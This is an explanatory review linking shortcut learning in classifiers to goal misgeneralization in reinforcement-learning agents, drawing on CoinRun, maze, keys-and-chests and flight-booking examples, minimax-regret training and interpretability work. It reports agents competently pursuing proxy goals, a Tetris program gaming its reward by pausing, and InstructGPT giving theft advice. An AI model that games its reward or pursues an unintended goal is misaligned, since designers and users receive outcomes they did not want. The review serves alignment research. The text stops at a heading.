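# Shortcut learning in arguments about inner alignment and goal misgeneralization

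## Shortcut learning and the analogy with learned goals

Shortcut learning is a common failure in machine learning. A neural network learns a rule that gives the right answers on its training data and similar data, but fails under changed conditions where the intended rule would still work. For example, an image classifier, which labels pictures, may recognise cows by the grass around them and then miss a cow on a beach. Relying on grass is not a mistake by the standard of the classifier's training, because grass and cows appeared together in nearly every training picture.

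Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend, have extended this idea from labels to goals. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, and Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, argued that an agent, meaning a system that chooses actions in an environment, can learn a goal that happened to match the intended one during training. When circumstances change, the agent stays competent but acts as if it is pursuing the wrong goal, which both papers call goal misgeneralization. This is part of the problem of inner alignment, which is how to make the goal a trained system pursues match the objective its designers trained it on.

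### Four classes of decision rule

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard account of shortcuts. Every trained network implements some decision rule, a mapping from inputs to outputs, and the paper sorts these rules into four classes, each nested inside the one before. In its worked example, a small network has to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right.

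The widest class contains every possible rule, including useless ones such as answering "star" whenever the picture contains a white pixel (pictures of both kinds do). A narrower class contains the rules that classify the training pictures correctly. Some of these depend on accidents of the particular training set and fail on new pictures from the same source, which is overfitting. A still narrower class contains the rules that also work on those new pictures. Most benchmarks test only for this, because practitioners usually split one dataset at random into training and test sets. At least three rules pass such a test: classifying by shape, by number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), and by location. The innermost class contains the intended solution, shape, which still works when the objects are moved or resized. A shortcut is a rule that works on new pictures from the same source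 but fails when the objects are changed in these ways.

Geirhos and colleagues trained a standard three-layer network on this task. It did very well on new pictures with the old layout. When they broke the link between location and category, its accuracy fell to chance, so it had learned location. Shape and location indicated the same category in every training picture, so the training data could not have favoured shape over location. This condition, in which several solutions fit the training data equally well, is called underspecification. Breaking the link between location and category was a distribution shift, and the pictures without that link are out-of-distribution.

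Geirhos and colleagues concede that which rule counts as intended depends on who is judging. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) distinguishes four grounds on which researchers object to a correlation: it is irrelevant to the task, it does not generalise, a human would not use it, or it does social or ethical harm. A correlation can be objectionable on one ground but not on another. For example, a medical classifier might use a real sign of disease that no radiologist knows. A human would not use that sign, but the hospital would be glad that the classifier did. The designers of an agent write down a reward, but it settles what they want only if they wrote it correctly.

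### Where shortcuts come from

A shortcut can arise only if some feature in the data correlates with the right answer. Collecting more data seldom removes such correlations, since many of them reflect how the world is. Cows, for example, do mostly stand on grass. Whether a network learns the shortcut depends on its inductive bias, meaning everything in the architecture, training data, loss and optimizer that makes it learn one solution rather than another that fits equally well. Geirhos and colleagues give an example for each of these four parts. A convolutional network, whose design makes location hard to use, could not have learned the star-and-moon shortcut. Changing the training data can block a particular shortcut. The usual loss function for classification encourages learning to stop once the network has found one simple predictor, and the usual optimizers favour simple functions.

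In *Sometimes less is more*, Paren (2026) finds no consensus on what "simple" means and lists rival definitions, including the fewest straight pieces in the decision boundary, the lowest frequency and the shortest description. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, avoid this problem by separating two properties of a feature: predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the label, and availability, which is how easily a network can extract it from the input. They built datasets in which a core feature matched the label 90% of the time and a shortcut feature matched it less often but had a much larger amplitude in the input. When the shortcut matched the label 85% of the time and had 64 times the core feature's amplitude, the networks relied on the shortcut more than a statistically optimal classifier would. Linear models showed little of this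 bias, but a single nonlinear hidden layer was enough to produce it.

This makes the problem worse than the star-and-moon case suggests. The data in that case did not favour either feature, whereas in these experiments the data favoured the core feature and the networks still tended to rely on the easier one.

Availability also varies with the learner. Paren trained two architectures to work out whether a hidden half of a string of bits contained an odd or even number of ones, which gets harder as the string gets longer. Transformers, the architecture behind language models, handled noisy features better but had difficulty with complex ones, and plain multilayer networks showed the opposite pattern. The transformers had about 35 times as many parameters and different training settings, so architecture may not explain the whole difference.

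The feature a network uses is also easy to misidentify. Geirhos and colleagues illustrate shortcuts with a picture of a cat that has the skin texture of an elephant. Standard networks label it "elephant", and Geirhos and colleagues conclude that such networks rely on texture and largely ignore overall shape. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object that such pictures force a choice between two cues and spread the texture across the background as well. They instead suppressed one cue at a time. A conventionally trained network kept 80% of its accuracy without texture but only 28% when they scrambled local shape, compared with 76% for human participants. A modern training recipe raised the network's figure for scrambled local shape to 62%. On this evidence, networks and people still differ, but in something other than their use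 of texture. A failure under distribution shift shows that a network did not learn the intended rule, but not which rule it learned. The same caution applies to naming the goal an agent has learned.

### From features to goals

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts and receives a numerical reward, and training adjusts its policy, the rule it uses to choose actions, to increase that reward. The best-known case of goal misgeneralization comes from the video game CoinRun. The rewarded coin was always at the end of the level during training, and the agent learned to run to the end. This is analogous to shortcut learning in classifiers.

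| | Classifier | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Training signal | Label | Reward |
| What the designers want | Intended rule (go by shape) | Intended goal (collect the coin) |
| What coincides with it in training | Shortcut feature (location) | Proxy goal (reach the end of the level) |
| Distribution shift | Changed test images | Changed environment |
| Result | Wrong labels | Competent pursuit of the proxy goal |

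Langosco and colleagues set out two necessary conditions for goal misgeneralization. First, training must be diverse enough to teach robust skills. Otherwise, agents tend to memorise sequences of actions that fail in a new setting, a loss of competence called capability misgeneralization. Second, there must be a proxy that correlates with the intended goal in training and diverges from it later. The agent earned high reward in training, so whatever it was pursuing must have correlated with reward there.

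The conditions are necessary but not sufficient. Langosco and colleagues also think them weak, since almost any real-world task calls for diverse training and complex environments are full of proxies. On their account, whether goal misgeneralization occurs therefore depends mostly on whether the inductive bias favours the proxy. It might do so because the proxy uses simpler features, a point for which they cite Geirhos and colleagues, or because the proxy is denser, meaning that the agent meets it more often than the intended goal. Their example is evolution, which selected for reproductive fitness and produced humans who care more about food and love than about the number of their descendants. The density argument is less direct, because training never rewards the proxy as such. A plausible reading is that an agent learns to value frequent steps towards a rare reward more easily than the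 reward itself.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, give the second condition a mathematical form. Call each particular layout of the environment a level, θ, and let V(π; θ) be the reward that a policy π can expect there. A level fails to distinguish the two goals if every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the true goal:

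argmax V_proxy(π; θ) ⊆ argmax V_true(π; θ)

Training on such a level can never penalize a policy for pursuing the proxy. Their first theorem shows that including some distinguishing levels may not be enough. Scale total reward to lie between 0 and 1, and suppose training stops within ε of the best achievable average. If distinguishing levels make up a share of training no larger than ε, then some policy that meets this stopping criterion pursues the proxy perfectly after deployment. This is because a policy that fails only on those levels lowers its average reward by at most their share of training. The theorem proves that such a policy exists, but whether training finds it depends, again, on inductive bias, which they leave out of the model.

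Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, offer direct evidence on that point. They trained agents in small mazes to reach one object of fixed colour and shape, such as a red cross. This leaves open whether the agent should later head for red things or for crosses, much as the star-and-moon pictures leave open whether shape or location matters. They then placed each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first. A single score per object predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of held-out pairs. Shape tended to matter more than colour, in line with earlier findings on convolutional image classifiers. In agents trained in two rounds with different objects, the preference for the first object's features persisted after the second round. These are toy agents with one architecture and one training run each,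 but in this setting a bias towards certain features does carry over into what an agent pursues.

However, not every shortcut an agent learns is a proxy goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues describe goal misgeneralization as similar to shortcut learning, but concerned with shortcut reward functions rather than shortcut policies. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) illustrates the difference. Its agents answered factual questions by searching the web and mathematical questions by running code. During training, an empty pair of answer tags accompanied the factual questions. When the experimenters added these tags to a mathematical question, the agent called the search tool. This does not suggest that the agent had stopped aiming at correct answers, since its shortcut rule for choosing a tool is enough to explain the error.

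### How the two founding papers use the analogy

Langosco and colleagues cite Geirhos and colleagues again when they place their work within research on distribution shift. They attribute goal misgeneralization to underspecification: several mappings from situation to reward fit the training experience in their game environments, so they call goal misgeneralization "unavoidable" when inductive bias and intention don't match.

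Shah and colleagues do not cite Geirhos and colleagues. They write of "spurious correlations" and, like the other paper, cite work by D'Amour and colleagues on underspecification. The difference in wording matters little, since Hermann and colleagues treat "spurious" and "shortcut" as largely synonymous, and *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) notes that researchers generally use such terms informally. Geirhos and colleagues and Shah and colleagues also share an example. A pneumonia classifier did well on X-rays from the hospitals in its training data and much worse on those from new hospitals, because it had learned to identify the hospital and relied on how common pneumonia was there. Geirhos and colleagues call this a shortcut, while Shah and colleagues, in an appendix, redescribe it as a system whose intended goal was to detect pneumonia and whose misgeneralized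 goal was to detect the hospital. They do the same for a skin-cancer classifier that responded to rulers in photographs of tumours, and for a classifier of wolves and huskies that responded to snow, which its makers had deliberately put in every wolf picture. Whether a classifier can properly be said to have a goal is disputable, and the redescription adds no new evidence about agents.

Their flight-booking example avoids that dispute, because the assistant in it has an explicit goal. It books flights for a user, Alice, by giving each flight a score, a weighted sum of its cost, its number of stops and whether it flies at night, and picking the highest. It learns the weights by searching for values that reproduce Alice's past bookings. Her true weights are [−1, −5, −3]: she dislikes expense, strongly dislikes stops, and dislikes night flights. The assistant happens to settle on [1, −5, 2].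 Both sets reproduce her two past bookings:

| Booking | Flight | Cost | Stops | Night | Score with [−1, −5, −3] | Score with [1, −5, 2] |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Chosen | 7 | 0 | Yes | −10 | 9 |
| First | Rejected | 4 | 1 | Yes | −12 | 1 |
| First | Rejected | 8 | 1 | No | −13 | 3 |
| Second | Chosen | 8 | 0 | Yes | −11 | 10 |
| Second | Rejected | 5 | 1 | Yes | −13 | 2 |
| Second | Rejected | 7 | 1 | No | −12 | 2 |

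Each rejected flight yields one inequality, since the chosen flight must score at least as high. The first, for instance, is 7·cost + night ≥ 4·cost + stops + night, where the words stand for the weights. It simplifies to 3·cost ≥ stops, and so does one of the inequalities from the second booking. The four therefore reduce to three:

- 3·cost ≥ stops
- night ≥ cost + stops
- cost + night ≥ stops

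Alice's weights give −3 ≥ −5, −3 ≥ −6 and −4 ≥ −5. The assistant's give 3 ≥ −5, 2 ≥ −4 and 3 ≥ −5. All six inequalities are true because every flight Alice rejected had a stop. A heavy penalty on stops therefore explains her behaviour by itself, and the other two weights can be positive, negative or zero, as in [0, −5, 0].

Now suppose Alice must choose between two non-stop flights, a day flight that costs 4 and a night flight that costs 9. Her own weights score them −4 and −12, but the assistant's weights score them 4 and 11, so it books the expensive night flight. In the test case that Shah and colleagues construct, the assistant also picks the available flight that Alice would rate worst. A single past booking of a cheap non-stop flight over a more expensive but otherwise identical one would have ruled out the assistant's weights. The example proves that a harmful goal can be consistent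 with correct feedback. It doesn't show how often a learner would acquire such a goal, because the bad weights were stipulated.

### Wrong feedback and underspecified feedback

The two literatures classify reward hacking differently. Reward hacking, which alignment researchers also call specification gaming, is unintended behaviour that scores well because the reward itself was wrong. Geirhos and colleagues count it as shortcut learning. Their example is a program that was meant to learn Tetris but learned to pause the game so as never to lose. This example fits their own definition poorly, because they define a shortcut as a rule that works until conditions change, and pausing defeats the designers' purpose even in the setting where the program trained.

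The alignment papers distinguish the two. Shah and colleagues say that in goal misgeneralization the feedback was correct but underspecified, so more than one goal was consistent with it. They compare three objectives: the one the designers intend, the one they build into training, and the one that best describes the system's behaviour. A gap between the first two, as with the Tetris program, is a failure of outer alignment, the problem of choosing the right objective. A gap between the second and third, as with the flight assistant, is a failure of inner alignment. In Langosco and colleagues' practical test, a system that games its specification scores highly on the reward function, while one that misgeneralizes its goal scores poorly on it in the new environment. The essay *Outer vs inner misalignment* instead sorts failures by whether incorrect training rewards or inductive biases were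 primarily responsible.

The distinction matters for the remedy, since better feedback would have fixed the Tetris program, while the flight assistant needed more varied bookings. The distinction is easy to apply when the reward is a formula that anyone can evaluate in a new situation, and harder when the feedback consists of human judgements. Shah and colleagues meet this difficulty with InstructGPT, an early language model that OpenAI trained on human ratings to be helpful, truthful and harmless. It gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. If the raters had seen few harmful requests, the model may have learned to "give an informative answer", a proxy goal that the ratings did not test. But the raters had instructions to put helpfulness above harmlessness during training and may have rewarded such answers, in which case the feedback was at fault. One of the model's developers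 guessed that the ratings on such questions were noisy, with some raters preferring the harmful answer and others not, and Shah and colleagues leave the case undecided.

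## The CoinRun and maze experiments

Langosco and colleagues trained agents in four video games. A program computes the reward in these games, so faulty feedback is easy to rule out. *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021), a forum post, described the first version of the experiments, and the conference paper followed in 2022. All four games are adapted from Procgen, a benchmark that generates levels automatically so that agents have to learn general skills instead of memorising routes. The agents saw only the pixels on the screen and typically trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps. In the main tests, they had not trained on the altered levels.

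### Four games

In CoinRun, a character starts at the left of the level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Touching the coin ends the level and gives a reward of 10, the only reward in the game. In training, the coin always stood at the far right, next to a wall. This placement came from *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), which introduced CoinRun to measure how well agents cope with new levels. For their test, Langosco and colleagues moved the coin to a random place that the agent could reach. The agent still dodged the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and went on to the end of the level. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses this result as its example of goal misgeneralization.

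In Maze I, a mouse looks for a piece of cheese. The original game places the cheese at random, but the experimenters created a correlation by fixing it in the top right corner during training. When they placed the cheese at random again for the test, the agent ignored it and went to the corner. CoinRun is therefore the better evidence that a benchmark can contain such a correlation without anyone having put it there to mislead an agent.

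In Maze II, the agent trained to reach a yellow diagonal line that appeared in random places, so it could not use location as a cue. It then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, and it went to the gem 89% of the time (n = 102, excluding mazes where the way to the gem led through the line). In the 2021 version, agents that had trained on a yellow gem almost always preferred a yellow star to a red gem. The agents chose colour over shape in both tests, but two tests cannot show that such agents prefer colour in general. Choosing the gem is also not clearly a mistake, since the training reward fitted "go to yellow things" as well as "go to lines". Langosco and colleagues count the choice as goal misgeneralization only if the designers wanted the agent to go to lines.

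In Keys and Chests, each key opens one chest, and only opening a chest earns reward. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. Test levels had twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless, but the agent still went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of the level trying to reach the keys in its own inventory, which the game displays in a corner of the screen. The proxy, collecting keys, is a means to the intended goal of opening chests, and it never coincided perfectly with that goal. This failure is also milder than the others, because an agent that collects every key and then opens every chest still earns the full reward, only later. The agent's reward was much lower in test levels than in training, though the maximum possible reward may have differed between the two.

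### What the CoinRun agent learned

An agent that runs to the end of the level may have the goal of moving right or the goal of reaching the wall where the coin used to be. Langosco and colleagues distinguished these possibilities by examining the agent's actor and critic. The actor is the policy, which chooses actions. The critic estimates how much reward the agent can still expect from its current situation, and the training algorithm uses these estimates to determine which actions to reinforce. Both take input from the same image-processing layers.

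The experimenters gave the critic 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, some with a visible coin and some without. Its value estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. They then made the end wall permeable and let the agent play. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it passed through and kept moving right, even though the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall. The actor had learned something like "move right" and the critic something like "be at the wall".

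Langosco and colleagues point out that an actor could pursue a proxy even if its critic had learned the true value of every situation, so checking the critic isn't enough. However, the space behind the wall was new to both the actor and the critic, so the test shows how each extrapolates, which may differ from what it computed during training.

Interpretability evidence about the coin is less clear. *Understanding RL Vision*, an earlier study, had found that the coin raised the critic's estimate in the ordinary game. When jbkjr and Langosco applied the same tools to levels with moved coins, this effect mostly vanished. Several internal features still responded to coins, but only in combination with things such as buzzsaws or coloured ground, and the two researchers called these results somewhat inconclusive. Jacob Hilton, who co-wrote the earlier study, commented that the network had trained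 on the original CoinRun, whereas the altered levels came from the slightly different Procgen version, so more had changed in the images than the coin's position. Hilton still had "no doubt" that the agent was best described as trying to reach the end of the level.

### Varying the position of the coin

To test whether the fixed coin caused the failure, Langosco and colleagues trained a series of agents with randomly placed coins in a growing share of the levels. They found that goal generalization "greatly improved" when just 2% of the levels had such coins, and more randomization helped further. But 2% did not eliminate the failure. adamShimi, a commenter on the 2021 post, read its chart as showing that 2% reduced the frequency of failures to about a third. Abdel Sadek and colleagues overstated the result when they later wrote that 2% "prevents" goal misgeneralization in CoinRun. adamShimi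 also noticed that agents became more likely to die or get stuck as randomization increased, and suggested that these agents might have learned that running right was not enough but not become skilled enough to do more.

Shah and colleagues replicated the experiment at DeepMind with a different training algorithm and a network with memory, and averaged their results over ten training runs. Their agent also ran past the coin when it had trained only with coins at the end. They then varied how far from the end the coin could appear, rather than scattering coins across a few levels. Even agents that trained with coins only in the last 20% of the level generalised correctly to coins anywhere. However, they placed coins in steps of 10% of the level's length, so the last 20% contained three possible positions, and about two thirds of the training levels separated the coin from the end. That is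 far more than 2%, so the replication does not show that rare exceptions are enough for correct generalisation.

The reliance on location was harder to remove in Maze I. Langosco and colleagues let the cheese appear in larger and larger regions around the corner. Agents did better on fully random mazes as the region grew, but they kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. How much variation an agent needs evidently depends on the game as well as on the share of altered levels.

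### Whether the agent responds to the coin at all

An agent that runs right will touch some coins by accident, so its success rate means little without a baseline. Langosco and colleagues estimated how often an agent would hit the coin if it could not see the coin. Their standard agent missed the coin less often than this estimate predicted, which suggests it was slightly attracted to the coin. Shah and colleagues instead tested their agent with visible and invisible coins, and it earned nearly the same reward in both cases.

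In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tested a standard agent on 50,000 altered levels. It got the coin in 59.13% of them, while a crude program that randomly alternated between moving right and jumping right got it in 55.50%. The agent's higher score doesn't necessarily show that it sought the coin, because it had also learned to avoid monsters and lava, and a character that survives longer passes more coins. In one level, the agent jumped up and down against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

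The invisible-coin test by Shah and colleagues is the cleanest of these comparisons because it changes only whether the coin is visible and leaves the agent's skills as they were. It suggests that their agent did not respond to the coin. Langosco and colleagues used a different architecture and training algorithm, so their agents may have responded a little. Success rates are also not directly comparable across papers. Armstrong and colleagues note that their score differs greatly from the earlier one, and that one of the earlier paper's authors confirmed using a different baseline.

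Armstrong and colleagues also tried to correct the agent's behaviour without giving it any reward in the altered levels. Their proprietary algorithm, ACE, explored 50 of these levels and compared them with rewarded and unrewarded situations from training. It produced two hypotheses about the reward, one matching the coin and the other the right-hand end, and a human could choose between them from a picture of each. After further training on the chosen hypothesis, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels. An agent that pursued the average of both hypotheses, without a human choice, reached 65.42%. ACE still missed more than a quarter of the coins, even though it had practised in the test environment. But the result fits the diagnosis of underspecification, since specifying which of the two goals was right raised the score by about six percentage points.

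### Inside the networks

Behaviour alone does not show whether an agent fails to notice the intended goal or notices it and pursues something else. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined one of the maze agents that Langosco and colleagues had trained. This agent's training mazes had the cheese somewhere in the five-by-five region at the top right, unlike those of the agent trained with the cheese always in the corner itself. In about 5,000 mazes where the paths to the cheese and to the corner diverged at some point, the agent reached the cheese 71.4% of the time.

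The agent's choice between the cheese and the corner was partly predictable. A statistical model using three distances, including the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, predicted the choice with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese". The straight-line distance mattered even after Mini and colleagues allowed for the number of steps along the path. This suggests that seeing cheese nearby triggers cheese-seeking, and that the agent has at least two goals, reaching the cheese and reaching the corner, whose influence depends on the situation.

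Mini and colleagues also found where the network represents the cheese. About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a grid of numbers that roughly corresponds to the maze, and eleven of them tracked the cheese's position. To test whether these eleven channels affect behaviour, the researchers replaced their values with those from another maze. The agent's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect behaviour mainly, though not only, through the position of the cheese.

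Changing one of the 32,768 numbers in this layer was often enough to send the agent to a different part of the maze. But some locations were hard to target, and moving the cheese itself worked better than editing all eleven channels, so the network probably tracks the cheese in other ways too.

The CoinRun agent seems different. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, let such an agent ask an expert for its next move when it was uncertain. It asked most often at the far right wall, after it had already missed the coin, and rarely when it met a coin in the middle of a level. To find out why, they trained two helpers on the altered levels to decide when the expert should take over. A helper that saw the screen called the expert 11.4% of the time when a coin was visible and never when there was none. A helper that saw only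 the agent's internal representation called the expert less often with a coin present (6.1%) than without one (13.4%). This second helper tended to call near ledges, where many of the coins were.

Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's internal state probably does not represent the coin. The evidence is indirect, because a helper may fail to use available information, and this one saw only the network's second-to-last layer. The contrast with the maze agent is still plausible. During training, the maze agent has to locate the cheese because it moves around within a region, but the CoinRun agent can finish without locating the coin, which is always at the end. If the CoinRun agent does not represent the coin, the two failures call for different repairs. The maze agent already has a representation of the intended goal that could guide its behaviour, while the CoinRun agent would first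 have to learn one.

### Training where the agent falls furthest short

Adding varied levels is a simple remedy if designers know which variation matters. Abdel Sadek and colleagues looked for a method that finds the relevant levels without being told the proxy. It relies on regret, which is the gap between the best reward that any policy could expect in a level and the reward that the agent's policy can expect there:

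G(π; θ) = max V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

As before, θ is the level and π the agent's policy. The maximum runs over all policies π′. Suppose that one training level in a thousand puts the cheese away from the corner, and that an agent that always goes to the corner scores 0 there when 1 is possible. Its average regret is only 0.001, so training that maximises average reward would gain little by changing it. But its regret on those rare levels is 1. Minimax regret training therefore looks for the policy with the lowest regret when an imagined adversary picks the mix of levels that makes that regret greatest.

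Their second theorem shows that this rules out goal misgeneralization in principle. If a policy's worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest achievable, then after deployment its average reward is within ε of the best possible, whatever mix of levels it meets. A policy that can see the whole level can act optimally in every level, so the lowest achievable worst-case regret is zero. The trained policy's worst-case regret is therefore at most ε, and its average regret on any mix of levels can't exceed that. When the agent sees only part of the level, zero regret may be impossible and the guarantee weakens.

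The adversary has to look for levels with high regret rather than low scores. Every policy scores 0 in a maze where walls cut off the cheese, so an adversary that minimised the score would choose such mazes, and the agent would learn nothing from them. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried minimising the score, around 80% of the stored levels were unsolvable in most of their training set-ups. Regret in an unsolvable maze is zero, because no policy could have done better.

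In practice, the programs approximate the adversary with a store of levels. They repeatedly generate new levels, estimate the agent's regret on each, keep those with the highest regret and train the agent on them. An agent that pursues the proxy does well on ordinary levels, so these drop out of the store, and the rare levels on which the two goals call for different behavior accumulate. A more advanced method, ACCEL, also adds slightly altered copies of stored levels.

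In three small gridworlds modelled on the earlier games, Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared these methods with ordinary training, which samples levels at random. The share of levels that distinguished the goals ranged from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison.

| Gridworld | Usual training level | Level that distinguishes the goals | Share needed for ordinary training to work |
|---|---|---|---|
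| Cheese in the Corner | Cheese in the top left corner | Cheese anywhere | About 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Cheese and dish in the same square | Cheese and dish placed separately | About 1% |
| Keys and Chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | About 10% |

The 2% that helped so much in CoinRun is evidently not a general threshold. In Cheese in the Corner, all the regret-based methods generalised correctly when 1% of levels were distinguishing levels, and some did so at lower shares. The strongest version of ACCEL was robust in all three gridworlds at every share above zero. In Cheese on a Dish, when distinguishing levels were very rare, 1,500 million steps of ordinary training did not match what most regret-based methods achieved in 200 million.

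That strongest version relied on a separate program to calculate the best possible score in each level, and such help would seldom be available. A more realistic version uses the highest score the agent has achieved in a level as an estimate of the best possible one. In Keys and Chests, ACCEL with this estimate did worse than ordinary training. Agents rarely stumble on a high score when chests are scarce, so the method underestimated their regret on exactly the levels that mattered. The methods also fail if there are no distinguishing levels to amplify, unless the program that alters stored levels can create some.

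The experimenters also biased the dish experiment toward the proxy by showing the dish in six input channels and the cheese in only one. With one channel each, even ordinary training was fairly robust when distinguishing levels were rare. This directly demonstrates that an easily available feature can lead an agent to learn the wrong goal, but it also means that the 1% threshold depends partly on how the experimenters represented the dish. Outside such gridworlds, the method would also need a correct reward in the rare levels it seeks out, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that designers may get the reward wrong in exactly those levels.

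## Telling a wrong goal from a missing capability

An agent that fails in a new situation may lack the skill it needs, or it may use its skill to pursue the wrong goal. Shah and colleagues show both failures in one DeepMind agent. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in a 3D world full of obstacles, in an order that changed between episodes. It gained reward for visiting the correct next sphere and lost reward for visiting a wrong one. In training, an expert bot that knew the order was often present for part of an episode. The agent learned to follow this bot and to remember the order after the bot left, although training never directly rewarded following.

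When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which is capability misgeneralization. When they instead replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that always went to a wrong sphere next, the agent followed it skilfully around the obstacles and collected repeated penalties. The agent received its past rewards as an input, so it had the information needed to detect the mistake.

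The agent that followed the anti-expert did worse than one acting at random. An agent that does nothing or moves randomly usually ends with a reward of 0 or 1, while this one used its navigation skills to reach the wrong spheres and ended far below zero. Langosco and colleagues point out that a capable agent with a wrong goal can steer towards arbitrarily bad states, whereas an incapable agent can only cause accidents. But a wrong goal doesn't always do more damage than a missing capability. The agent that hoarded keys before opening chests mostly lost time.

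A definition of goal misgeneralization therefore has to include the condition that the agent remains competent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes goal misgeneralization as drawing incorrect general lessons from training data, a description that could also cover the agent with the flipped view.

### Agents and devices

Langosco and colleagues' formal definition compares two explanations of a trajectory τ, the path that a system takes through its environment. On one explanation, the system is an agent that seeks some reward R. On the other, it is a "device" d, a fixed rule that maps each observation to an action without aiming at anything. Since nobody knows in advance which reward or which rule is the right one, the definition averages over all the candidates, weighting each by its prior probability η:

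p_agent(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) · η(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) · η(d)

A policy misgeneralizes its goal if it earns low reward in the new environment and p_agent(τ) is greater than p_device(τ), on average, over its trajectories τ there. We can then use Bayes' rule to infer which goal R it is probably pursuing, since the probability of R given τ is proportional to p(τ | R) · η(R), where η(R) is the prior probability of R.

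Langosco and colleagues calculated both quantities in a 20-by-20 gridworld. Each agent's goal was to reach one particular square, with every accessible square equally likely in advance. The agents headed for their square but made some of their moves at random. The devices' only input was the type of square ahead (empty, wall, start or goal). The results are negative logarithms, so a lower number means a better explanation.

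| Trajectory | −log p_agent | −log p_device | Published probability of "agent" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the usual place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Wanders at random from an unfamiliar start | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Goes to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

For the misgeneralizing trajectory, the difference is 30 − 14.1 = 15.9. With natural logarithms, this makes the trajectory e^15.9, or about eight million, times as probable under the agent explanation as under the device explanation. For the wandering trajectory, the difference is 72 − 69 = 3 in favour of the device explanation, which makes the trajectory about 20 times as probable under that explanation. If both explanations start out equally probable, the probability of "agent" is then 1/(1 + e³) ≈ 0.047. The published figure of 0.0674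 corresponds to a difference of about 2.6, which is consistent with 72 and 69 being rounded.

The agent explanation does well on direct paths because a single goal accounts for every step, whereas no goal accounts for a random walk. The result also depends on what the devices can observe. If they could observe their own position, they could reproduce more paths, but the prior would be spread over far more rules.

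This calculation checks the definition rather than showing anything about neural networks, because the researchers scripted all four kinds of trajectory. They acknowledge that the method quickly becomes intractable in large environments and that it is hard to choose a sensible prior over goals. They classified their CoinRun and maze agents by watching what the agents did. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used a simpler test, which works when the experimenter can specify the proxy in advance. They scored each agent on both goals and treated a low score on the true goal with a high score on the proxy as a sign of goal misgeneralization.

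### Capability as ease of tuning

Shah and colleagues' definition applies to any learning system. It has two parts:

- A system is capable of a task in some setting if it can learn to do the task well there with quick tuning, compared with learning it from scratch. The tuning might be a better prompt or a little extra training.
- A system's behaviour is consistent with a goal if the behaviour, without any tuning, amounts to doing that task well.

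Goal misgeneralization occurs when a system can do the intended task in a new setting, but its behaviour there fits some other goal and not the intended one. Shah and colleagues call their account of capability provisional, and they do not require the system to represent a goal internally or to want anything.

The two definitions can classify the same agent differently. An agent that walks competently to the wrong place but would need long retraining to do the intended task meets Langosco and colleagues' definition, while Shah and colleagues would call this a capability failure. The CoinRun agent may be such a case. It probably does not represent the coin, in which case its classification under Shah and colleagues' definition depends on how quickly it could learn to recognise coins. For their own examples, Shah and colleagues require only that the system visibly keep some capabilities after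 the shift, which is a weaker check than tuning the system and testing whether it can do the intended task.

The distinction is also hard to draw because any behaviour is ideal for some goal. The agent with the flipped view, for instance, did very well at staying near the top of the map. Shah and colleagues exclude such cases by requiring a "non-trivial" task, and Langosco and colleagues do so by limiting the candidate goals and comparing them with devices. Both solutions require some judgement.

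Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, give a stricter definition. It requires an agent to act optimally for the training objective U in every training condition, and then, in new conditions, to act optimally for some other objective Ũ while doing very badly by U. They prove that if U and Ũ have the same optimal policies throughout training, and the training method may produce any agent that is optimal there, then it may produce one that misgeneralizes. Like Abdel Sadek and colleagues' first theorem, this shows that the failure is possible but not how likely it is. Real agents are seldom exactly optimal, so the definition describes an ideal case. It also places no limit on what Ũ may be, so the agent stuck at the top of the map could still meet the second requirement.

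### Four more cases

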